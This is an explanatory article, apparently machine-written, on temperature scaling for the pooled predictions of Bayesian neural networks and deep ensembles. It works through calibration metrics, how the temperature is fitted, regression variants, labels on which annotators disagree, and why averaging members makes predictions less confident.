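# Temperature scaling of the predictions of Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

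## Averaged predictions and what it means for them to be calibrated

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal, and it usually outputs a probability for every class. These probabilities are often systematically off. For example, answers given a probability of 90% may be right only 75% of the time. Temperature scaling corrects them after training, using a single number that makes all predictions less confident or all of them more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared it with correction methods that have many more adjustable parameters, and it did better than any of them on most of the image classifiers tested.

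Bayesian neural networks and ensembles make predictions by averaging the outputs of many networks. People build them largely to get better probabilities, but the averages often still need correcting. This section follows a prediction from the raw output of one network to the average to show why correction is needed and what it is applied to.

### From scores to an average

A classification neural network outputs a list of raw scores, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results.

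p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a network gives three classes logits of 3, 1 and 0 for some input, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. These probabilities are the network's predictive distribution for that input, and the largest, 84.4%, is its confidence. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

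Ordinary training ends with one setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead. The modeller first chooses a prior, p(w), which describes plausible weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to the training data D:

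p(w|D) ∝ p(w) · p(D|w)

The result is the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data and agree with the prior. In principle the prediction for a new input x is an average over every possible network, with the posterior as the weighting. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners take M settings of the weights and compute a plain mean:

p(y|x) = (1/M) · Σ_m p(y|x, w_m)

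Each of the M networks is called a member, and the pooled prediction is the mean of the members' softmax probabilities. With two members, if one gives a class 90% and the other gives it 50%, the pooled prediction gives it 70%.

A deep ensemble uses the same formula without a posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained the same architecture several times, five by default, and averaged the predicted probabilities. Each network started from different random weights and saw the whole training set in a different order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with ensembles of decision trees, made results worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

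Researchers disagree about whether ensembles count as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one true model lies within the chosen family and gradually concentrates on it, while an ensemble combines several models into a richer one. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) treats an ensemble as a crude posterior made up of a few isolated points. The distinction matters little for temperature scaling, since the pooled prediction has the same form either way.

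### Where the members come from

The main methods differ in how closely they follow the posterior and in what they cost.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) takes a long random walk through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The weight settings recorded along the way become the members whose predictions are averaged. The method becomes exact as the length of the walk approaches infinity, but *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) notes that one recent run on modern architectures needed more specialised chips than most users can get.

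*Mean-field variational inference* approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, fitted to be as close to the posterior as possible. Each member is a random draw from these Gaussians. The method doubles the number of parameters to learn, and it tends to understate the uncertainty because it ignores how weights depend on one another.

The *Laplace approximation* places one Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary network that has already been trained. The curvature of the training loss at those weights sets the Gaussian's width, so the Gaussian is wide where the loss barely changes as a weight moves. People often apply the method to the last layer alone.

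*Monte Carlo dropout* randomly switches off units of the network during prediction, a technique normally used only in training. Each pass through the network lacks different units and so counts as a different member. This takes little computation, though Arbel and colleagues cite work showing that the resulting predictions can still be over-confident.

*Separately trained networks* are the members of a deep ensemble. Each one needs a full training run, so ensembles are small; *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) uses five or ten. The members settle in different regions of weight space, whereas variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually explore the area around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, attribute the strength of ensembles' uncertainty estimates to this spread. However, when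 Seligmann and colleagues measured closeness to the true posterior by comparing predictions with those from a very compute-intensive MCMC run, several modern single-solution methods came closer than deep ensembles, and ensembles of those methods came closer still.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

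P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

This concerns only the top answer. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from full calibration, a stricter condition under which the probabilities of all classes must match the frequencies. A model is over-confident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and under-confident when it is lower.

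The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, typically ten to twenty intervals of equal width. In each bin one takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. The gap is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15, and if there are no other predictions the ECE is 0.15. Now add 100 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 65 are right. That bin has a gap of 0.05, and the ECE over all 200 predictions is 0.10. The ECE doesn't show that the model is over-confident in one bin and under-confident in the other. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also report a signed version without the absolute value. Here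 it is −0.05, which means the model is over-confident on average. Opposite errors can cancel in the signed version, though in their experiments most models were either over-confident on nearly all predictions or under-confident on nearly all of them.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 70% confidence and gets 45 right, and makes 50 at 90% confidence and gets 35 right. If all the predictions share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. If each confidence level has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.20. Bins that are too wide can hide calibration errors, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports cases of this on real models with the usual 15 bins.

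Bins that are too narrow inflate the ECE. With one prediction per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that always has 90% confidence has a gap of 0.1 nine times out of ten and a gap of 0.9 the tenth time, so its ECE is about 0.18 when the true error is zero. The bias is smaller with ordinary bins, but *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to compare models after recalibration. Networks also tend to be very confident, so when bins have equal width, the one or two highest-confidence bins usually contribute most of the ECE, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. Bins with equal numbers of predictions give more accurate estimates. Small differences in ECE are weak evidence of a real difference in calibration, particularly between papers that bin differently.

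Even a perfect measurement of calibration would not capture discrimination, the ability to give different predictions to inputs whose true answers differ. If ten classes are equally common, a model that assigns each class a probability of 10% for every input is right 10% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but its predictions are useless.

This problem also arises in practice. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a correction method that Gupta and Ramdas recommended in 2022 for its low calibration error. The method replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without making the results add up to one. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced measured miscalibration to a seventh of its original value, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On the 100-class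 version of the data, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

### Scores that also reward discrimination

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) detects this kind of failure. It is the average, over all predictions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A true answer given 90% probability has a loss of 0.105, one given 10% has a loss of 2.30, and one given 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. The loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average.

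The Brier score penalizes a prediction by the sum, over classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The penalty for a single prediction is at most 2. Some papers, including one by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, also divide by the number of classes, so with ten classes two papers can report Brier scores that differ by a factor of ten for the same predictions.

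Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected score is best when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Any proper score splits into a part for miscalibration and a remainder that depends on how well the predictions separate the cases. The 100 predictions at 90% confidence show the split. Let each be a yes-or-no question, so that a wrong answer leaves 10% for the truth:

| | Stated confidence 90% | Corrected to 75% | Difference |
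|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.655 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| Brier score | 0.420 | 0.375 | 0.045 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The model is right 75 times out of 100 in both columns. Lowering the confidence to 75% removes the miscalibration, and the scores fall by the amounts in the last column. The remaining NLL of 0.562 arises because the model cannot tell the 75 questions it gets right from the 25 it gets wrong, and remapping its probabilities cannot reduce it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) uses this relation to measure calibration error without bins, as the largest improvement in a proper score that remapping the model's own probabilities could give.

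A better NLL does not prove better calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that ensembling may improve proper scores while making the stated probabilities less reliable. An ensemble can gain so much discrimination that its NLL falls even as its calibration gets worse. A correction applied afterwards then has more calibration error to remove than it would for a single network.

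### Why the correction needs held-out data

We cannot use the training examples to measure how far off a model's probabilities are. Guo and colleagues explain that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by raising its confidence, and training keeps raising it. In one of their runs on the 100-class images, the probabilities became less trustworthy through the later part of training, with NLL on unseen data getting worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

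Such a network is close to 100% accurate on its training examples, so confidence near 100% looks justified there. A correction fitted to those examples would preserve the over-confidence or increase it. The correction therefore needs to be fitted to held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to train the weights. For the CIFAR images, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 examples, fitted the corrections on another 5,000, and measured the result on a further 10,000. The final test needs separate examples because a correction tends to look slightly better on the data used to fit it. The examples used for fitting can also be used to choose training settings, but they should come from the same source as the data the model will be used on.

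Held-out sets are usually small because their examples can't be used for training. Berta, Holzmüller and their colleagues give this as the reason for restricting corrections to simple families of functions. Temperature scaling is one of the simplest corrections, with a single parameter fitted by minimising NLL.

In the literature on Bayesian neural networks, "temperature" refers to two different operations. The predictive temperature rescales finished predictions, while the posterior temperature widens or narrows the distribution over weights before any predictions are computed and averaged. Narrowing this distribution often improves the predictions.

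## What fitting a single temperature does to a prediction

For a single network, applying the predictive temperature T means dividing every logit by T before taking the softmax:

p_T(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and moves the probabilities closer together, while a temperature below 1 widens the gaps and raises the top class's probability. The network with logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave its three classes 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At T = 2 the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. At T = 0.5 the logits are 6, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. As T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1.

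### Predictions that have no logits

A pooled prediction is an average of probabilities, so it has no logits of its own. Temperature scaling still works on it, because the formula has an equivalent form that uses only the probabilities:

p_T(class k) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Temperature scaling gives the same result whether it divides the logits or the log-probabilities by T. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit z_k minus log S, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Dividing by T gives z_k/T minus (log S)/T, and the last term drops out of the softmax because it is the same for every class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give this proof in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* and note that some papers define the method with logits and others with log-probabilities.

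At T = 2, the rule is to take the square root of each probability and divide by the sum of the roots. The roots of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205, which sum to about 1.461, so the rescaled probabilities are 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, as before. At T = 0.5, the rule is to square each probability and divide by the sum of the squares. A pooled prediction of 70% against 30% gives squares of 0.49 and 0.09, so the larger probability rises to 84.5%. Rescaling the members' predictions before averaging them gives a different result from rescaling the average, as the next section discusses.

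A class whose pooled probability is exactly zero stays at zero at every temperature, so the NLL is infinite if that class is the true one. Replacing zeros with a tiny positive number avoids this.

### From Platt scaling to one parameter

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of fitting a single temperature to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter rescaling to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. If the best multiplier for the log-odds was 1, the forecasts passed. A multiplier above 1 meant that the forecasts varied too little, and one below 1 meant that they varied too much.

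In 1999 John Platt converted the scores of support vector machines, classifiers whose scores have no probabilistic meaning, into probabilities. He mapped each score z to σ(az + c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−az − c)), where σ is the sigmoid function, and chose a and c to fit labelled data. Changing a stretches or compresses the scores, and changing c shifts them all towards one of the two answers.

Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes in three ways. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + c, where W is a full matrix and c a list of shifts. Vector scaling allows only one multiplier and one shift per class. Temperature scaling keeps a single multiplier, 1/T, for all classes and drops the shifts. For a 110-layer network on the 100-class images, with 5,000 held-out examples for the fit, the results were:

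| Correction | Parameters | ECE | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 27.8% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.5% | 38.8% | 2.56 |

Matrix scaling had twice as many parameters as examples and overfitted badly. Vector scaling ended up with nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that one number can mostly describe the miscalibration of these networks. The pattern was weaker on text. On a five-way classification of film reviews, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reached an ECE of 1.65%, against 2.56% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling slightly worsened a news classifier's ECE, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

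### How the fit works

The mathematics of the fit is easier in terms of b = 1/T, the inverse temperature. With n held-out examples, the NLL to minimise is

NLL(b) = (1/n) · Σ_i [ log Σ_j exp(b · z_ij) − b · z_i,true ]

where z_ij is the logit of class j for example i, and z_i,true is the logit of that example's true class. For a pooled prediction, log-probabilities take the place of the logits. The first term inside the brackets is convex in b, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and the second is a straight line. The NLL is therefore convex too, and a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

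Its slope has a simple form. Let E_i be the average logit of example i, weighting each class by its rescaled probability. Then

slope = (1/n) · Σ_i [ E_i − z_i,true ]

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected if the rescaled predictions were correct. Multiplying both sides by b and subtracting the same normalising term shows that the average log-probability of the true class also equals the average expected if those predictions were correct. A prediction's expected negative log-probability under its own distribution is its entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, so after the fit the NLL on the held-out data equals the average entropy of the predictions. Before the fit, an over-confident model typically has an NLL well above its average entropy.

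The calculation is very fast. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Bisection also works, because b should be larger if the slope is negative and smaller if it is positive. The members don't have to run again if the pooled probabilities are stored.

The fit fails if the model gets every held-out example right. Lowering T then always lowers the NLL, so the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes 100% confident. This is a risk for accurate models with small held-out sets. A model with a 0.5% error rate has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 200 held-out examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the labels slightly or forbidding temperatures below 1. Forbidding them guarantees that the correction never adds confidence, but it is unsuitable for under-confident pooled predictions, which need a temperature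 below 1. One mistake rules out a temperature of zero, and the NLL then has a single best finite T, provided the true class tends to have an above-average logit.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) derives the standard error of a T fitted to held-out data, for yes-or-no predictions whose true temperature is 1. With m examples, it is about 1/√(m·I), where I is the average of p(1 − p) · [log(p/(1 − p))]². If every prediction is 90% confident, I is 0.43. With 5,000 examples the standard error is then 0.02, and an error of that size moves a 90% prediction by less than half a percentage point. With 100 examples it is 0.15, enough to turn 90% into 87%. According to the paper, temperature scaling is about twenty times more data-efficient than estimating the calibration error without assuming its shape. For accurate models, the formula implies that rarer errors make T harder to estimate, because I falls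 to 0.21 at 99% confidence and 0.05 at 99.9%, although the paper states the opposite.

### What stays the same

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature preserves their order, so the ranking of the classes for each input stays the same. The most probable class does not change, so accuracy cannot change either, as the table above shows.

Changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model gives one input probabilities of 60%, 38%, 1% and 1%, and another 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%. The first prediction is more confident, but at T = 0.5 its top probability rises to 71%, while the second's rises to 82% because none of its other classes has a probability close to the top one. If the least confident predictions go to a human for checking, a different temperature can therefore select different cases.

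Temperature scaling can also change the average probability a model gives each class. Suppose a model gives class A 99% on half of the inputs and 20% on the other half, with the rest going to class B. On average, class A gets 59.5%. At T = 2, the 99% becomes 90.9% and the 20% becomes 33.3%, so the average rises to 62.1%. Each prediction is less certain, but the overall split between the classes is less even. Mattei and Loureiro warn of this effect, which could mislead someone who uses the averaged probabilities to estimate how common a class is.

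### Three worked cases

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by T. Setting T = 2 therefore lowers a confidence of 90%, which has log-odds of log 9 ≈ 2.197, to 75%, which has log-odds of log 3 ≈ 1.099.

If a model always states 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time, the fit gives T = 2, which halves its log-odds and lowers its confidence to 75%. If a model always states 75% but is right 90% of the time, the fit gives T = 0.5, which doubles its log-odds and raises its confidence to 90%. Both models become perfectly calibrated. A single temperature is enough because each model's stated confidences are all off by the same amount in the same direction.

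Now mix the two kinds of prediction in equal parts. The over-confident half would need T = 2 and the under-confident half T = 0.5, but the fit has to choose one value for both. It returns T of about 1.28:

| | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Entropy after | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-confident half | 75% | 90% | 85% | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| Under-confident half | 90% | 75% | 70% | 0.608 | 0.439 |
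| All predictions | 82.5% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 0.517 | 0.517 |

Confidence on the over-confident half has moved a third of the way to the true accuracy. On the under-confident half it has moved further away, from 15 points too low to almost 20. The bottom row satisfies the fitting condition, with average entropy and average NLL both equal to 0.517. In the rows above, the two quantities differ by 0.17 in opposite directions, so the differences cancel in the average. The condition cannot guarantee calibration at every confidence level because it constrains only the average.

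The fit favours the over-confident half because the slope of the NLL weights each gap between accuracy and confidence by the log-odds of the prediction, so a gap at 90% confidence counts twice as much as the same gap at 75%. The fit lowers the NLL only from 0.526 to 0.517, whereas separate temperatures for the two halves would lower it to 0.444. The ECE, with each half in its own bin, falls only from 0.150 to 0.148. No single temperature can calibrate both halves, because the more confident predictions are the less accurate ones, and with two classes a temperature cannot reverse the order of their confidences.

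Changing the fitting rule doesn't help. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) noted that tuning a temperature cannot achieve calibration at every confidence level, so they proposed choosing T to make average confidence equal accuracy on the held-out data. In the mixed case, average confidence and accuracy are both 82.5% before any scaling, so their rule gives T = 1 and leaves confidence 15 points off in both halves.

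On real image classifiers the two rules mostly agree. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, Clarté and colleagues found that the two temperatures never differed by more than 0.14, and that their rule, matching the averages, gave the same or slightly lower ECE each time. For one network on the ten-class images, minimizing NLL gave T = 1.78 and reduced the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0%, while matching the averages gave T = 1.86 and reduced it to 2.5%. Clarté and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which their rule does clearly better. The agreement on real networks makes sense if, as Seligmann and colleagues observed, most models are either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions, because one temperature can then remove most of the error. But for another of Clarté's networks, on the 100-class images, the fitted T was only 1.07 and the ECE fell only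 from 5.3% to 4.6%.

Overlap between classes is one known cause of such leftover error. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows that temperature scaling works less well as more inputs could plausibly belong to either of two classes. The paper shows this in a theoretical analysis, on artificial data made of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and on standard datasets with wrong labels added. Ordinary training makes a network confident both inside and outside the overlap, but only the predictions inside it need softening. A modified form of Mixup, which trains the network on blends of examples, performed much better as the overlap grew. Another possible response is to choose a different temperature for each input, which a later section covers.

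### Why this correction and not another

Any number of formulas could make a prediction less confident. Mattei and Loureiro give two results that single out temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling changes a prediction no more than is needed to reach a given entropy, when the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%, which have an entropy of 0.36, and we want a less certain prediction with an entropy of 0.9. Many sets of three probabilities have that entropy. The closest to the original is the one produced by a temperature of about 2.7, which is roughly 12%, 26% and 62%. The same holds for any prediction with a single top class and no zero probabilities. This result is known as an information projection, and versions of it go back at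 least to 1978.

In a related derivation, Guo and colleagues require the average logit of the true class on held-out data to equal the average expected logit, the condition introduced earlier. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to the held-out examples that meet this condition, temperature scaling has the greatest total entropy, so it adds no more certainty than the condition requires.

These results don't show that the corrected probabilities are right. The information projection takes each prediction's target entropy as given, but calibration depends on choosing that entropy well, and a single temperature sets it for all inputs. In the mixed case above, each rescaled prediction is the closest one to the original at its new entropy, but half of them have moved in the wrong direction.

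The other result is about methods such as matrix scaling, which apply a linear function to the logits or log-probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a function keeps the top answer, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged for every possible set of scores, it must be temperature scaling. It can also add the same amount to all the logits, but the softmax ignores this. A more flexible correction that never changes the top answer therefore has to be nonlinear.

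This explains part of the method's appeal, but other linear corrections don't always reduce accuracy. Vector scaling left the error rate in the table at 27.8%, and Mattei and Loureiro report that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if one restrains its parameters carefully. They consider it an open question why a single temperature works so well, since the ideal correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple problems.

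### Predicting a quantity instead of a class

Many networks predict a number, such as a person's age, by outputting the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian for each input. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) adapts temperature scaling to these networks by multiplying every σ by the same number s. The means stay the same, so the prediction errors do too.

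Up to a constant, the average NLL is log s + A/(2s²), where A is the mean squared standardised residual. A standardised residual is the error of a prediction divided by its stated standard deviation. Setting the slope to zero gives the answer without any search:

s² = A = (1/n) · Σ_i (y_i − μ_i)² / σ_i²

Suppose the errors of four held-out predictions are 1, 2, 0.5 and 3 times their predicted standard deviations. The squares of these ratios average 3.56, so s = √3.56 = 1.89, and every predicted standard deviation nearly doubles. Raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T and renormalising multiplies its variance by T, so for a single Gaussian, using T = s² is the same as multiplying the standard deviation by s.

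An average of several Gaussians is not a Gaussian, so Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, summarised the members with one mean and one variance. The variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 4, the pooled mean is 12 and the pooled variance is 4 + 4 = 8. They applied this to Monte Carlo dropout, with four imaging datasets and three architectures, and fitted s to the pooled variance.

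The pooled uncertainty was too small in all twelve combinations, with s between 1.26 and 3.98. When Laves and colleagues left out the disagreement between members and rescaled only the members' own variances, s was always larger, between 1.46 and 6.07. Averaging over members had supplied some of the missing uncertainty, but never all of it. For one network that estimated age from hand scans, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained only about half before the correction. After it, intervals meant to contain 99% contained about 99% on every dataset. Intervals meant to contain a smaller share sometimes became too wide, which Laves and colleagues attribute to small held-out sets and to errors that don't follow a Gaussian. A single s changes only the width of the distribution, not its shape.

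Errors in the stated standard deviations can also cancel when a single s is fitted. Levi and colleagues call a model calibrated if the mean squared error among cases with the same predicted variance equals that variance. Suppose half the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 2 and the other half too large by a factor of 2. The mean squared standardised residuals of the two halves are 4 and 0.25, so s² is their average, 2.125, and s is 1.46. Scaling by s then adds 46% to the standard deviations that were already too large.

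Checks that average over the whole dataset can miss this kind of problem. *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) extends full calibration from classes to quantities. It requires that, among all cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. In one of the paper's examples, a straight line fitted to curved data appears nearly calibrated when judged by how many outcomes fall below each predicted percentile, but the paper's statistical test, applied to the same 50 validation points, rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated.

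### When people disagree about the labels

We have assumed so far that each held-out example has one correct label, but in many datasets the label is a majority vote. If 70% of annotators see a cat in a blurred photograph and 30% see a dog, the dataset stores only the label "cat".

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how this biases the fit. Suppose the model gives "cat" 80% on many such photographs. The majority vote is always "cat", so fitting to it pushes T down to make the model more confident. A randomly chosen annotator answers "cat" 70% of the time, so fitting to individual labels pushes T up to make the model less confident. In an artificial problem where one of three groups of points was ambiguous, fitting to majority votes gave T = 0.62. This lowered the ECE measured against the votes from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE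 measured against individual annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%.

They found the same bias with real annotators. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in the ten-class dataset, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of about 3,100 sentence pairs, on whether one sentence follows from the other. Tao and colleagues used half of each dataset for fitting and half for testing. The ECE in the table is against individual annotators:

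| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | T fitted to majority votes | T fitted to all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% (T = 2.03) | 1.5% (T = 3.18) |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 4.5% (T = 2.04) | 0.9% (T = 3.07) |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% (T = 3.41) |

More flexible corrections fitted to the majority votes did no better than the single temperature, so the problem was the labels rather than too few parameters. One label per example is enough to fix this if it comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Fitting to these labels gave almost the same temperature as using all 51 annotators, because the NLL averaged over random labels equals the NLL against the full distribution of labels.

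Either temperature can be appropriate. The probabilities estimate how often the model will match the consensus if the temperature was fitted to votes, and how often it will match one person's label if the temperature was fitted to individuals. Anyone who reports the probabilities needs to know which of these rates they estimate.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison with nine combinations of network and dataset, again on CIFAR-10H images and ChaosNLI sentence pairs. Fitting the temperature to single labels rather than to the distributions of human labels gave a worse Brier score against those distributions in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.003 on the images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on the sentence pairs. The temperature fitted to the human distributions was about 1.3 times the one fitted to single labels on the images, and 2.2 to 3.5 times on the sentence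 pairs.

The direction of these gaps is weak evidence, because the comparison temperature minimised the Brier score itself on the other half of the same test set, while the ordinary temperature minimised NLL on separate validation data. Part of the large gap on sentence pairs may come from that difference in examples, since ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which people disagree unusually often. Dogah does not use the results on one half of ChaosNLI to test whether larger networks have larger gaps, because all three networks were right only 50% to 53% of the time there. The comparison by Tao and colleagues is cleaner, since both temperatures come from the same examples and the same loss.

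## Why averaging changes confidence, and when to apply the temperature

The average of several networks' predictions is never more confident than the networks are on average, and it is usually less confident. Networks tend to be over-confident after ordinary training, so averaging usually improves calibration. If the networks are already calibrated, their average is usually under-confident and needs a temperature below 1. Calibrating each network before averaging can therefore leave the average badly calibrated.

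### Why the average is less confident

Suppose one member gives three classes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 70% and 10%. Both have a confidence of 70%. The averaged prediction is 45%, 45% and 10%, so its confidence is only 45%.

The same argument works for any number of members. The pool's top class has a pooled probability equal to the mean of what the members give that class, and no member gives any class more than its own top probability. Therefore

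max_k (1/M) · Σ_m p_m(k) ≤ (1/M) · Σ_m max_k p_m(k)

The two sides are equal when all the members have the same top class.

Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so the pool's entropy is at least the average of its members' entropies. The difference is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members to the pool, which is zero only if all the members make the same prediction. For example, if two members give a class 90% and 50%, their entropies are 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509. The pool gives the class 70% and has an entropy of 0.611. Its confidence equals the members' average because they agree on the top class, but its entropy is higher because they disagree about how likely that class is.

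Calibration also depends on accuracy, which averaging usually raises. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, combine this with the inequality for confidence. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, the pool's average confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. A pool that is more accurate than its average member, as ensembles are usually built to be, must then have higher accuracy than confidence, so it is not calibrated even though its members are.

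For yes-or-no questions, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of the effect. Let p be the probability of yes, and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Their measure is

DC = average of [ (y − p)² − p(1 − p) ]

A calibrated model has a DC of zero, because its squared error averages p(1 − p). Over-confidence makes DC positive and under-confidence makes it negative. For a pool of M members,

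DC(pool) = (1/M) · Σ_m DC(m) − (1/M²) · Σ_i Σ_j average of (p_i − p_j)²

The subtracted term measures how much the members disagree. If the members are over-confident, disagreement reduces the pool's over-confidence, and if they are calibrated, it makes the pool under-confident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a result of the same form for a wider family of scores, in which the pool's under-confidence is twice the expected disagreement.

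Before deep ensembles existed, forecasters knew that averaging changes confidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the averaging of experts' probabilities back to at least 1961. It credits Stephen Hora with showing in 2004 that averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts, and notes that an average of well-calibrated forecasts may be poorly calibrated.

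### An example with two members

Two ensemble members answer yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely. Each member sees its own cue, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent. Each member gives 80% probability to the answer its cue points to, so both are perfectly calibrated.

Both cues are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. The members therefore agree on 68%, and they are right on 64/68 = 94.1% of those.

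| | Share of questions | Pool's confidence | Pool's accuracy | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 68% | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Members disagree | 32% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The pool's average confidence is 70.4%, but its accuracy is 80%, counting a tie as half right. The formula for DC gives −0.058 because the members' probabilities differ by 0.6 on 32% of the questions.

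A temperature of 0.5 on the pool corrects both rows exactly. It squares the probabilities and renormalises them, so 80% becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94.1%, and 50% stays at 50%. The correction is exact because evidence from independent cues multiplies the odds. One cue makes the odds 4 to 1, and two cues that agree make them 16 to 1. Squaring the probabilities gives the same odds.

The right temperature depends on how many mistakes the members share. If both members always saw the same cue, the pool would already be calibrated and T would be 1. If they were both right on 72% of the questions and both wrong on 12%, each would still be right 80% of the time, but when they agreed, they would be right only 85.7% of the time. Those are odds of 6 to 1, so the right temperature would be 0.77.

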